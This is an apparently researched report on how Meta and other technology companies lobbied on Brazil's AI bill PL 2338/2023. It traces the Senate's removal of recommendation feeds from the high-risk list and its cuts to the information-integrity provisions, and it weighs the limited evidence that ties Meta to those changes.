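# Meta's lobbying on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

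## The bill, its path through Congress and what Meta had at stake

PL 2338/2023 (the AI bill) is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it in March 2025 and has not voted on it.

Press reports name Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, among the companies that opposed three parts of the bill. One dealt with recommendation systems, the software that selects, ranks and distributes content to users, as in the Instagram feed. Another dealt with information integrity, the bill's term for an information environment that is reliable, diverse and accurate and that respects free expression. The third was a chapter on copyright in the works that developers use to train AI.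 Senators removed recommendation systems from the list of high-risk uses and cut back the provisions on information integrity, but they kept the copyright chapter. Other technology companies and their associations lobbied on the same points, so the changes that suited Meta are not in themselves evidence that Meta caused them.

### How a bill becomes law in Brazil

A bill must pass both houses of Congress, the 81-member Senate and the 513-member Chamber of Deputies. The house where it begins votes first, and the other then reviews the text. If the reviewing house approves it unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. If the reviewing house amends it, the bill returns to the first house, which decides whether to keep the amendments. Since the AI bill began in the Senate, senators will make Congress's final decision on any changes by the deputies. Senator Eduardo Gomes,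 who wrote the Senate's version, called the December 2024 committee vote only "the first step", to be followed by the Chamber and then the Senate again, according to the meeting transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024).

Most of the drafting happens in committee, where one member, the rapporteur (*relator*), does most of it. The rapporteur studies the bill, writes a report and recommends which amendments to accept. The rapporteur may also replace the whole text with a new one, called a substitute, and may keep revising it until the committee votes. Colleagues can reject the report or demand a separate vote on a single amendment, but they start from the rapporteur's text. Anyone who wants a clause removed from a Brazilian bill therefore has good reason to lobby the rapporteur, or a senator whose amendments the rapporteur is likely to accept.

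Gomes, a member of the Liberal Party from the state of Tocantins, was rapporteur of the AI bill in committee and on the Senate floor. Senators filed 198 amendments in committee and withdrew four. Gomes accepted 27 in full and nearly 60 in part.

### Three levels of risk

In the first article of *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Pacheco (2023) gave the law two aims, to protect fundamental rights and to ensure that AI systems are safe and reliable. By mid-2024 Gomes had added the aim of encouraging responsible innovation, according to slides by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br (2024). The mid-2024 text defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that, with some degree of autonomy, infers from the data it receives how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

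The bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to people's lives and fundamental rights. It prohibits some outright. Gomes's last version, for example, prohibited any system meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, remain legal, but the companies behind them have extra duties, including impact assessments and bias checks. All other systems carry much lighter obligations. Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose and generative AI that poses a systemic risk.

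Gomes kept the high-risk list open so that the public bodies enforcing the law could add uses later, provided they gave their reasons. He told the committee that a closed list would make the rules static and give an unfair advantage to firms whose risky uses were not on it. He also made a concession to business. An earlier draft required companies to do a preliminary assessment of a system's risk, but the final version only recommends this as good practice.

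### The Senate, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 the president of the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a law on AI. Pacheco introduced the resulting bill on 3 May 2023. Dates after that are from the Senate's official record of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. On 16 August 2023 the Senate's presidency joined the bill to five others on the same subject and sent them all to the CTIA, a temporary committee on artificial intelligence chaired by Senator Carlos Viana. Gomes became rapporteur a week later.

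The CTIA held 14 public hearings. The first ten, between 17 October and 1 November 2023, began with the jurists' report and went on to health, universities, crime, elections and the effects of AI on industry. By the other four, in July and September 2024, there was a draft, and speakers could address its details, such as the risk categories on 1 July and self-regulation on 4 September. The speakers listed for 3 July included a government-relations manager from Google Brasil and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. No speaker at any of the hearings is listed as a representative of Meta.

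In December 2024, as the committee's vote approached, Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers the Brazilian Congress, reported that it was coming a year late. Gomes had filed his first full report on 7 June, and the committee scheduled a vote for 12 June, then cancelled the meeting. On 18 June he read out a new version. Senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton asked for time to study it, and the committee approved the second round of hearings. Gomes read a further revision on 4 July. On 9 July the committee postponed the vote again, the same day Senator Marcos Rogério filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote. The Senado Federal record gives no reason for the postponement and doesn't show whether his requests caused it or whether any company played a part.

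Little happened in public before 28 November apart from the September hearing and a handful of amendments. That day, Gomes read another revision and the committee prepared to vote on 3 December. On 2 December, eight senators filed 47 amendments, including those to take recommendation systems off the high-risk list. The committee moved its meeting to 5 December and approved Gomes's text that morning.

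The committee decided by symbolic vote, after a deal between the party groups, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. In a symbolic vote the chair declares the result without calling on members one by one, so no roll call shows how each committee member stood on the final text. Anyone tracing the changes has to rely on the amendments, the record of who proposed them, and Gomes's explanations.

The full Senate granted the bill urgent treatment the same day and voted on it five days later, on 10 December 2024. It was one of seven items on the agenda, according to the session transcript in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Senators had filed another 45 amendments for the floor. One senator withdrew 14 of their own, Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31, and the parties dropped all their requests for separate votes. The Senate then adopted the committee's text with one wording change,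 in article 44. Four senators recorded their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Seven competing bills were archived.

The Senate passed essentially the text of 5 December. If companies influenced that text, they must have done so by then, through the rapporteur, the committee's members or the party leaders who made the deal.

### The Chamber of Deputies, 2025 and 2026

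The Senate sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In an act dated 4 April, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special committee to examine it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). A special committee replaces the several standing committees that would otherwise each examine such a broad bill. This one was to have 34 full members and 34 alternates, according to Congresso em Foco (2025).

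Deputy Luísa Canziani became chair of the committee and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur. Their programme, Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, with opposing views on each panel, followed by Ribeiro's report and a committee vote. The committee held 12 hearings in 2025 and was still gathering opinions on 24 November, at a seminar in the north-eastern city of Fortaleza. Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarised the seminar for the committee's members in *Informação Técnica*.

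On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. He cited Ribeiro's still unfinished report, other business blocking the Chamber's agenda and the need to talk to the Senate first. Without an agreement, deputies could spend months on changes that senators, who vote after them, then reject. A longer delay followed in July, until after the October 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to the Senate's news service in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026).

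The deadlock continued after the elections. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, published on 23 November 2026, the columnist Leitão (2026) gave a different explanation for it, blaming a group of deputies whom the government has come to regard as a "big tech caucus". In his account, the companies want to delay the vote for as long as they can, and will then try to strip the bill of substance and leave the hard questions to later regulation.

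This is a columnist's interpretation, and it does not mention Meta by name. His concrete examples concern another bill, PL 4675/2025, on competition in digital markets. They include letters that industry associations distributed to deputies' offices and a vote that the Chamber pulled from its agenda. Motta's reasons in June were procedural, and they neither confirm nor rule out pressure from companies. The AI bill's delay is well documented, but any explanation of its cause is an inference.

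The Chamber has since passed the competition bill, which now goes to the Senate, Vilanova (2026) reported on 3 December in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*. Headlines from that week about Brazil regulating "big tech" refer to this bill, not PL 2338/2023. The competition bill's passage suggests that the deputies Leitão describes can delay a vote for months but cannot always prevent it.

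As of 5 December 2026 the Chamber had not voted on the AI bill, but a little time remained in the present legislature. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess that begins on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). The deputies elected in October take office on 1 February 2027.

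### Meta's interests in the disputed provisions

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and it uses AI both to rank the posts in its feeds and to choose which advertisements each user sees. The bill's definition of AI covers systems that produce recommendations, so the law would reach those feeds whether or not they were listed as high-risk. Listing them would have imposed the heaviest duties short of a ban. The provisions on information integrity affected content moderation, because Meta relies on automated systems to find posts that break its rules and to remove them or show them to fewer people. One of those provisions would have allowed regulators to classify more systems as high-risk because of the danger they pose to information integrity. The copyright chapter affected Meta as an AI developer. In 2024 it was training its Llama models on very large collections of text and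 images, and a duty to disclose protected works, respect refusals and pay for use would have made that more expensive. Google had much the same interests because of YouTube's recommendations, its advertising business and its own AI models, which helps explain why so much of the reporting treats the companies as a group.

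## How Meta and its industry reached senators, and what is documented

As the CTIA prepared to vote in early December 2024, Brasil de Fato named Google and Meta among the opponents of the AI bill, along with Brazil's main industrial lobby, the CNI (National Confederation of Industry), but did not say what Meta had done to oppose it. The news site Núcleo followed the lobbying on this bill in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024). *How Big Tech Killed Brazil's "Fake News Bill"* (2025), by the investigative outlet Agência Pública, used internal messages, entry logs and interviews to reconstruct Meta's methods. Neither investigation identifies a document, meeting or named lobbyist through which Meta addressed senators on the AI bill before they passed it on 10 December 2024, or quotes a statement by Meta about the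 bill.

In 2023 the companies openly fought PL 2630/2020, the Fake News Bill, which would have made online platforms liable for some of the content they carry. *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* (Martins, 2025) reports that Meta bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying the bill would hurt small businesses, and that Google put a warning on its Brazilian homepage. The Chamber called off its vote that May because the bill lacked support. The competition authority then investigated Google and Meta, and the federal police opened a case against Google and others. Both inquiries ended without result, according to *Brazil*, by the Dutch research group SOMO. Martins argues that the damage to their reputations led the companies to change strategy. They did not publicly oppose the AI bill, and sympathetic senators and experts with ties to organisations that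 the companies fund made their arguments instead. Martins attributes this conduct to "big tech" in general and gives no example involving Meta.

### Meta's lobbyists in Brasília

Núcleo identified 75 people in government relations at 15 technology companies in Brazil, and 19 of them worked for Meta, more than for any other company, according to Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025). Google had 10, or 13 with YouTube, while TikTok and Uber had seven each. Fourteen of Meta's 19 had previously held public posts, a slightly higher share than the two-thirds among all 75.

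Núcleo found these people on LinkedIn by snowball sampling, following the site's recommendations from one relevant profile to the next. It counted everyone who listed a job in public policy, government relations or something similar. The method misses lobbyists who have no profile or do not name their employer, and Núcleo left out anyone employed by a trade association, so the true total is probably higher. Meta's share of it could be larger or smaller. The figures date from 2025 and do not show who worked on which bill. But about half of the 75 took their jobs between 2021 and 2023, so much of the network already existed when senators were rewriting the AI bill.

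Agência Pública found from entry logs that two of Meta's public policy managers each entered the Chamber of Deputies more than 100 times between July 2022 and May 2025. But the AI bill didn't reach the Chamber from the Senate until March 2025, so most of those visits took place before the Chamber had the bill.

Agência Pública reports only one meeting at which Meta discussed AI bills with Brazilian politicians, and it took place after the Senate vote. On 2 April 2025, former president Jair Bolsonaro visited Meta's office in Brasília with Valdemar Costa Neto, the president of his Liberal Party. Murillo Laranjeira, Meta's senior public policy director in Brazil, led the conversation, and six colleagues joined him. They explained why Meta thought several bills, including the Fake News Bill and others on child protection and AI, would harm the company and the internet in Brazil. More senior people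 at Meta had approved the visit, and everyone present had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The April 2025 meeting is the clearest evidence that Meta objected to AI legislation in Brazil and took its objections to politicians. The Chamber had received PL 2338/2023 sixteen days earlier, and the Liberal Party is also the party of Eduardo Gomes, the Senate rapporteur. But Agência Pública does not say which AI bills Meta's staff raised or which provisions they disliked. Senators had also approved their text the previous December, so the meeting cannot explain what it contained.

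Company lobbyists kept visiting after the Chamber set up its special committee on the bill. *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers' Positions on AI Rules*, by the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, counts at least 83 visits between 20 May and October 2025 by lobbyists from Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It gives no separate figure for Meta, and its detailed examples on the AI bill concern OpenAI and IBM. Log entries alone are weak evidence of influence. In one example, Deputy Vitor Lippi met an OpenAI lobbyist on the day he argued in committee for lenient rules, but he told Aos Fatos that the meeting came after the hearing and did not affect his position.

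### What Meta told a Senate committee

On 12 June 2024 Margareth Kang, a public policy manager at Meta, spoke by video at a Senate hearing on AI in elections. The Committee for the Defence of Democracy held the hearing, not the CTIA. Representatives of X, Google and TikTok also spoke. Senators were thinking about the AI bill too, since the CTIA was due to vote on it that afternoon.

According to the transcript in Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão de Defesa da Democracia* (2024), Kang said that Meta had long used AI to recommend and rank content in its feeds, short videos (Reels) and advertising system. Kang said the company had also long used AI for what Meta calls integrity, which includes enforcing its rules on what users may post. Kang then described Meta's safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated images, tests for weaknesses in its models and a rule that political advertisers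 must disclose their use of AI. Kang also said Meta was committed to giving people more control over AI-based feeds and recommendations.

Kang did not mention the AI bill or ask senators for anything. X's representative, Renato Monteiro, came closer to lobbying when he said that X had taken an active part in Brazil's discussions of AI regulation, and that any rules should reflect the different ways platforms work, including how they rank and amplify content. Kang's testimony confirms that Meta had a stake in the bill, but it is not evidence that Meta campaigned against it.

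The CTIA had held its own hearing on elections and disinformation on 31 October 2023. The transcript, Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), lists nine speakers from universities, research institutes, the federal government, the internet steering committee and the newspaper industry, and none from a platform. Meta is not on the speaker lists for the committee's other hearings either, so if it argued its case to the CTIA, it did so outside the hearings.

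### Trade associations, law firms and the CNI

Núcleo reported for the Rainforest Journalism Fund that the technology sector lobbied on the AI bill through associations, law firms and well-known lobbying groups. It did not say which of them acted for Meta. Agência Pública has reported that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft use the same kinds of intermediaries across Latin America.

Meta has ties to at least two such associations in Brazil. Meta and Google belong to the Digital Council (Conselho Digital), and Câmara-e.net, an e-commerce association, also represents Meta, according to SOMO. Because an association speaks for all its members, it is hard to assign responsibility for a document even after it becomes public. In 2023, for example, evangelical deputies received a text claiming that the Fake News Bill would lead platforms to remove Bible verses. Agência Pública says that Meta produced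 it. SOMO cites news reports that Câmara-e.net claimed to have written what seems to be the same text.

The CNI's part in the AI bill is better documented. It took its proposals directly to the Senate and to the ministry responsible for industry, as the ministry confirmed to Núcleo. The CNI wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI rather than its development, and to limit oversight to risks named in the law. Gomes did not accept that limit and left the high-risk list open to additions. Two researchers wrote in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato that the CNI also wanted to remove the bill's protections for workers. Gomes's version of 28 November 2024 dropped most of those protections, including measures to reduce the risk of mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions affecting workers. Rafael Zanatta, a director of the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil,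 told Núcleo that the CNI had "significant influence" on the bill.

The CNI had its own reasons for this, since the bill places duties on businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. Agência Pública reported that, according to people involved in the earlier negotiations over the Fake News Bill, technology companies' lobbyists had pressed national confederations with little connection to technology to oppose that bill. Núcleo does not report that they pressed the CNI in the same way over the AI bill, so the confederation's successes cannot be credited to Meta.

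Technology companies and manufacturers also faced organised opponents. In April 2024, associations from music, film, publishing and journalism asked senators in an open letter to add protections for creators to the bill. The letter is available from the record industry's association, Pro-Música Brasil (2024).

### The Washington trip and the amendments

In March 2024 a delegation that included senators and the vice-chair of the CTIA travelled to Washington. Martins reports that they met US officials, think-tank staff and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but does not list Meta. Two senators on the trip later filed dozens of amendments that would have weakened the bill, some of them in identical language.

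*Missão Parlamentar para Washington, DC* (2024), a planning document from the previous month, matches this trip in date, destination and subject. In it, Movimento Brasil Competitivo, an organisation that links business and government, proposed taking 20 people to Washington to study AI policy, learn about the American approach and seek "international alignment". The draft agenda consisted mainly of federal agencies and research centres, and included the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, but no individual technology company. If this was the same trip, someone added the meetings with executives later.

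Identical wording suggests that the amendments had a common author, which could have been a company, a trade association, the trip's organisers or a senator's staff. If it was a company, the reported meetings make Amazon, Google or Microsoft more likely than Meta.

Sources who worked in the Senate or followed the CTIA told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. Núcleo did not link any particular amendment to a company, not even the one from Senator Marcos Rogério that took recommendation systems off the high-risk list. It said the practice was hard to trace from public information.

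On other bills, journalists have traced amendments to lobbyists through metadata, which records who created a file and when. Agência Pública found that a lobbyist for the Digital Council, then called the Digital Citizenship Institute, had written at least 12 suggested amendments to the Fake News Bill on a single day in April 2022. Several deputies then presented them. On PL 2628/2022, a bill to protect children online, the news site Intercept Brasil found that a Meta lobbyist had written two amendments filed by a deputy, according to SOMO. One would have removed reporting duties for companies, and the other would have eliminated penalties.

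The Intercept's finding shows that Meta has used this method in Brazil, which makes the Senate sources' claim more plausible. But the finding concerns a different bill in a different house, and neither Núcleo nor Martins offers comparable evidence for the AI bill.

Deputies made a similar trip when the bill was in the Chamber. From 22 to 25 September 2025, the rapporteur Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the committee's chair Luísa Canziani and its vice-chair Adriana Ventura toured Silicon Valley with a parliamentary group that promotes free markets. Their hosts included OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia, xAI and Palantir, according to a cable from Brazil's consulate in San Francisco, Consbras São Francisco's *Comissão especial sobre IA* (2025). According to the cable, Apple raised no objection to the AI bill and was more worried about PL 4675/2025, the competition bill. Anthropic suggested that the law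 focus on areas that no existing agency supervised, but it also stressed the importance of mandatory safety testing before a model's commercial release.

The consulate did not list Meta among the hosts, but Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reports that Ribeiro visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. That may have been a different trip, since the cable records no visit to any of the three companies and Canziani told Aos Fatos that the free-market group had paid for the September trip.

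### The missing records

Brazil has no law regulating lobbying, although its Congress has been considering one for nearly two decades. In the United States, lobbyists must disclose their clients, the issues they work on and how much they spend. In the European Union, disclosure has shown that large technology companies are the leading force in lobbying. Britto (2026) points out that Brazil lacks the data to tell whether the same is true there.

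The Chamber answers requests for visitor records, but the Senate has refused them. Núcleo asked for the names of visitors who attended Senate sessions from 3 to 5 December 2024, when the CTIA held its final meetings and its vote. The Senate's security department refused, citing an internal directive that treats visitors' names as personal information under the data protection law. The Senate also refused Agência Pública's request for its entry records. The published logs therefore cover the Chamber, which did not yet have the bill. Sources inside the companies told Agência Pública that some visits go unrecorded and that staff keep other entries vague to avoid scrutiny.

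Written submissions are another gap in the record. Gomes's office invited comments on the bill from 24 April to 8 May 2024 and received more than 2,000 pages. On 17 May it had still not published them, and the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), a research centre in Rio de Janeiro, publicly asked for their release in its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024). If Meta sent comments, they would show in its own words what it wanted changed.

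Because so much of the record is missing, the lack of any documented contact between Meta and senators is only weak evidence that there was none. With at least 19 government-relations staff and a direct interest in the bill, Meta probably followed it closely and made its views known. This is an inference from Meta's resources and its conduct on other bills, and it doesn't show whom the company approached or what it asked for.

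### The defence of lobbying

Lobbying is legal in Brazil, and the industry defends it as a normal part of democracy. The Digital Council told Agência Pública that every individual, organisation or company has the right to take part in lawmaking. It said companies contribute technical, operational and legal arguments, and elected legislators are responsible for judging them. Canziani told Aos Fatos that her office met with everyone who asked, including companies, academics, civil society groups and workers, and that no meeting had interfered with her views or the committee's work.

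Zanatta agrees that lobbying is not in itself a crime, but he thinks some practices should be off limits. His examples, in Agência Pública, are dinners in Lisbon and texts that lobbyists draft for a legislator's aide to submit. A civil society representative who spoke anonymously to Aos Fatos objected to the difference in resources, saying that groups like theirs could visit Congress only once, at their own expense, while the companies' lobbyists were there every week.

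## How recommendation systems left the high-risk list and information integrity was cut back

The June 2024 draft of the AI bill classed engagement-driven feeds as high-risk and referred to information integrity in at least five articles. The version the Senate passed on 10 December removed feeds from the high-risk list, cut two of those references, and added an article leaving the regulation of online content to other laws. Gomes made these changes after 28 November, in the last week of the committee's work.

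| Provision | June 2024 draft | Report of 28 November | Text of 5 December, passed on 10 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds on the high-risk list | Art. 14, item XIII | Still listed | Deleted |
| Online content left to "specific legislation" | Absent | Absent | Art. 77 |
| Information integrity as a foundation of the law | Art. 2, item XV | Kept | Kept, tied to free expression |
| Information integrity as a ground for adding high-risk uses | Art. 15, item XI | Art. 15, with free expression added | Deleted |
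| Information integrity as a risk for AI developers to reduce | Art. 32, item I | Art. 31 | Deleted |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Art. 38 | Art. 42 | Art. 42 |

### The original entry

*Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Gomes, 2024) listed 13 high-risk uses in article 14. The last was the "production, curation, diffusion, recommendation and distribution" of content by internet application providers. It covered only activity that was large-scale, significantly automated and aimed at maximising the time people spent on a service and their engagement with it.

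Some later descriptions made the entry sound much broader than its June wording. Gomes called it the classification of "AI systems of internet applications", and Núcleo's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024) reported that an earlier draft had treated all AI applications on the internet as high-risk. Núcleo's later article for the Rainforest Journalism Fund is closer to the June wording, describing the deleted entry as covering the curation, recommendation and automated distribution of content.

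### What Instagram would have had to do

Instagram's feed is automated and very large, so the June draft would have treated it as high-risk if it ranked posts to maximise time and engagement. If Meta had denied that it did, article 16 would have let the company petition the authorities, giving its reasons and its own preliminary risk assessment.

If the feed counted as high-risk, article 18 would have required Meta to appoint a governance officer and document how the ranking system worked and why its engineers had built it that way. Meta would have had to keep automatic logs, test the system's reliability and security, and look for discriminatory results. It would also have needed representative training data and technical means of explaining the system's output.

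Articles 25 to 31 added an algorithmic impact assessment, an analysis of how a system affects people's fundamental rights. For Instagram, Meta would have had to set out the foreseeable risks (to adolescents, for instance), the benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people affected and the measures it was taking. It would have shared the assessment with the regulator and published the conclusions, leaving out trade secrets. Where possible, it would have involved the affected groups. Meta would also have had to assess the system continuously and update the assessment at least whenever the system changed significantly. Because Meta often adjusts its ranking, this could have meant a lot of repeated work.

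Users would also have gained the right, under article 6, to ask for an explanation of a recommendation, contest it and request human review. Article 8 let the company use another effective method where human review was impossible or disproportionately difficult, as it would be for every ranking decision on Instagram. The same article required that human overseers be able to override or stop the system.

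The high-risk label could also have affected liability in court. Under the draft, judges were to use the bill's definition of high risk when applying a Civil Code rule on dangerous activities, which can make defendants liable even if they were not at fault.

These duties concerned how Meta built, tested and explained its system. None required Meta to remove a particular post or show it to fewer people.

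The duties were already lighter by 28 November. According to Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Gomes had dropped the governance officer, made the preliminary assessment voluntary and removed large-scale use as a criterion for high risk. A week later he listed ten more amendments that he had accepted in part to remove "excessive requirements" for impact assessments. The duties Meta avoided when the feed entry was deleted in December were therefore lighter than those it would have avoided in June.

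### The amendments of 2 December

Senators Marcos Rogério (amendment 153), Mecias de Jesus (165) and Izalci Lucas (183) proposed removing the entry. Gomes accepted all three amendments at least in part. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he explains that the entry had proved "excessively generic" and that its technical imprecision could harm important sectors, including some connected with freedom of expression.

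Gomes could have reworded the entry to address its vagueness instead of deleting it. Amendments 177 and 179 would have kept the entry or changed it. Amendment 189, from Senator Rogério Carvalho of the governing Workers' Party, would have listed large-scale distribution and amplification of content on services that were open to minors or affected their rights. Gomes rejected all three. He rejected Amendment 189 on the grounds that article 13 already protected minors by banning systems meant for child sexual abuse material, but that ban doesn't cover how an ordinary feed ranks posts for a teenager.

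Marcos Rogério also proposed that only "specific legislation" could regulate the circulation of online content where rules might affect free expression. His proposed new article, set out in amendment 157, *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (Rogério, 2024), covered matters "including the use of AI for content moderation and recommendation".

Gomes did not accept amendment 157 at first. It is missing from the list of accepted amendments he filed on 3 December, and Núcleo reported its rejection, but it was on the list by 5 December. The two lists in Senado Federal's record of the bill are otherwise identical, so this was the only amendment he newly accepted between those dates. It became article 77. The timing suggests that it was one of the concessions that secured the deal between government and opposition, although neither side described it that way in the committee.

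Gomes had kept the high-risk list open, so regulators could have put feeds back on it after the deletion, perhaps because of harm to children or to health, both grounds in the June version of article 15. The new article 77 appears to prevent that. The CNI and technology companies had wanted oversight limited to risks named in the law. Gomes refused, but article 77 gives online platforms something close to that for their feeds.

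The article can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, it stops regulators from writing their own rules for feeds but leaves the bill's general duties in place. Marcos Rogério's justification supports this reading, since he objected to restrictions imposed by regulation rather than by statute. On the broad reading, the AI bill is not itself "specific legislation" on online content, so even its general duties cannot govern recommendation where free expression is at stake. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, seems to have read it broadly. In a statement that Núcleo quoted for the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it said pressure from technology companies and far-right parties had excluded moderation and recommendation systems "from the scope of the law", and called the companies' interference "concerning".

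On the narrow reading, Meta would still have some obligations for Instagram's feed. Gomes told the committee on 28 November that the bill kept a minimum set of rights and general duties whatever the level of risk. In the June draft, these included telling people they were dealing with an AI system, protecting their personal data and correcting discriminatory bias. Companies also had to secure their systems and be open about their safeguards. The bill's prohibitions and its rules on reporting serious incidents do not depend on the high-risk list either. But Meta would no longer have to carry out an impact assessment of the feed and publish its conclusions, or give users the right to an explanation and human review that comes with high-risk status.

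### What happened to information integrity

The definition of information integrity changed before the cuts. In June, Gomes defined it as a characteristic of information that, taken as a whole, was mostly accurate, consistent and reliable. The December text defined it as the result of an "informational ecosystem" that makes reliable, diverse and accurate knowledge available in time to promote free expression. The newer definition concerns the environment in which people get information, so it is harder to use to test whether a given post is true.

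The provisions had also softened. The June version of article 15 allowed regulators to add a system to the high-risk list if it endangered information integrity, democracy or pluralism, for example by spreading disinformation or speech that promoted hatred or violence. The wording that Gomes later deleted, which Brasil de Fato quotes, has no such examples and includes freedom of expression among the things at risk.

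Article 31 changed in a similar way. In June its predecessor, the first of two articles numbered 32, required developers of general-purpose AI to involve independent experts and to show that they had reduced foreseeable risks, including the spread of disinformation and hate speech. The later version required developers to identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks before putting a system on the market, but no longer mentioned disinformation or hate speech.

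Gomes removed the article 15 criterion and all of article 31 at the opposition's request. Article 31 also covered risks to fundamental rights and the environment, so deleting it went further than most discussion of information integrity suggests. That deletion affected Meta as the developer of the Llama models, while the article 15 criterion mattered more for its feeds. Developers of general-purpose and generative AI with systemic risk still have duties under article 30, such as preparing technical documentation.

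Accounts conflict on how much survived, even among the senators who made the deal. In the committee, Marcos Rogério read out a phrase about protecting the "reliability, accuracy and consistency of information" and said the provision was gone. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had kept the same phrase as one of the law's foundations. The committee record supports Brasil de Fato. Gomes's list of changes includes the deletions in articles 15 and 31 but none among the foundations, and government senators praised him at the same meeting for keeping the principle. The Senate made no relevant change on the floor. Marcos Rogério did secure the removal of two provisions that gave the principle practical effect.

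He did not get everything he asked for even there, because Gomes rejected his amendment 154 and kept the last part of article 42, on reporting serious incidents. In the June draft, the corresponding clause covered serious violations of information integrity, so a duty to report on the subject probably survives alongside the definition and the foundation.

### The censorship argument

Marcos Rogério objected that integrity is relative, and asked the committee who would have the power to decide what was reliable, accurate or consistent. He said the government had already created a kind of "ministry of truth" by giving an executive body the job of separating information from disinformation, and he did not want the AI bill to reinforce it.

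His amendment based the argument on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Brazil has incorporated into its law. Under article 19, a restriction on expression must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The argument is a serious objection to letting regulators use a ground as broad as information integrity to decide which systems need closer control. It is less convincing against the feed entry, which would have been part of the statute itself and would not have restricted any particular speech.

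Supporters said the opposition had misunderstood the concept of information integrity. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders told Núcleo that it was about "adjusting for greater reliability in the systems" and should not be used to force platforms to moderate individual content. Senator Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party called the disagreement artificial, since the bill did not deal with fake news or its spread. He gave the example of someone who asks an AI system for an article and gets one built on unreliable information. He argued that whoever produced the system was responsible, and that a paying customer was entitled to sound information.

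Costa's example fits article 31, which dealt with AI developers. It does little to defend the high-risk entry for recommendation systems, because those systems distribute what other people have made. Some of the bill's supporters also linked information integrity to false content. At the same meeting, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues presented it as a way of fighting deepfakes and the spread of lies, and the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, said only people who manipulate false news fail to defend it. These remarks gave the opposition some reason to expect that regulators would use the concept against content. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who supported the bill, acknowledged to Núcleo that specialists did not agree on what the term meant.

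The industry also argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. A legal opinion on Gomes's July version by the IAB, an institute of Brazilian lawyers, made the same point and warned that rules based on technical standards soon become obsolete. Gomes told the committee that he followed this principle. But the feed entry was consistent with it, because it named a use, the automated distribution of content to maximise engagement, in the law itself. The principle is a better argument against article 31, which placed duties on developers before anyone had put their systems to use.

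André Fernandes, director of a law and technology research institute in Recife, thought the cuts to information integrity weakened the text but might have little effect. He told Agência Brasil, in the report that Brasil de Fato republished, that they could prove "innocuous" because the principle remained among the foundations of the law. Rodrigues agreed that the principle was unharmed and called the provision Gomes had removed somewhat confusing.

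They are right that a court or regulator could still use the principle to interpret the rest of the law. But a company cannot be fined for failing to follow the principle unless another article turns it into a duty. Article 31 had done that for developers, and the article 15 criterion would have allowed regulators to do it for new kinds of system. Fernandes's optimism therefore depends on how regulators and judges interpret the remaining provisions. Rodrigues was less relaxed in the committee, where he said he wanted the full Senate to debate amendments 153 and 157. Five days later the parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes.

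### Who wanted each change

The companies' interest is clearest in the removal of feeds from the high-risk list. Congresso em Foco reported that big technology companies had lobbied against including feeds and that this was their main concern. It names Facebook among the affected services but does not say that Meta took part in the lobbying. Several people who took part in or witnessed the revision told Núcleo anonymously that large technology companies and their allies had argued that the restrictions could impair recommendation algorithms and limit free expression. Gomes also cited free expression as a reason for the deletion, though opposition senators were making the same argument.

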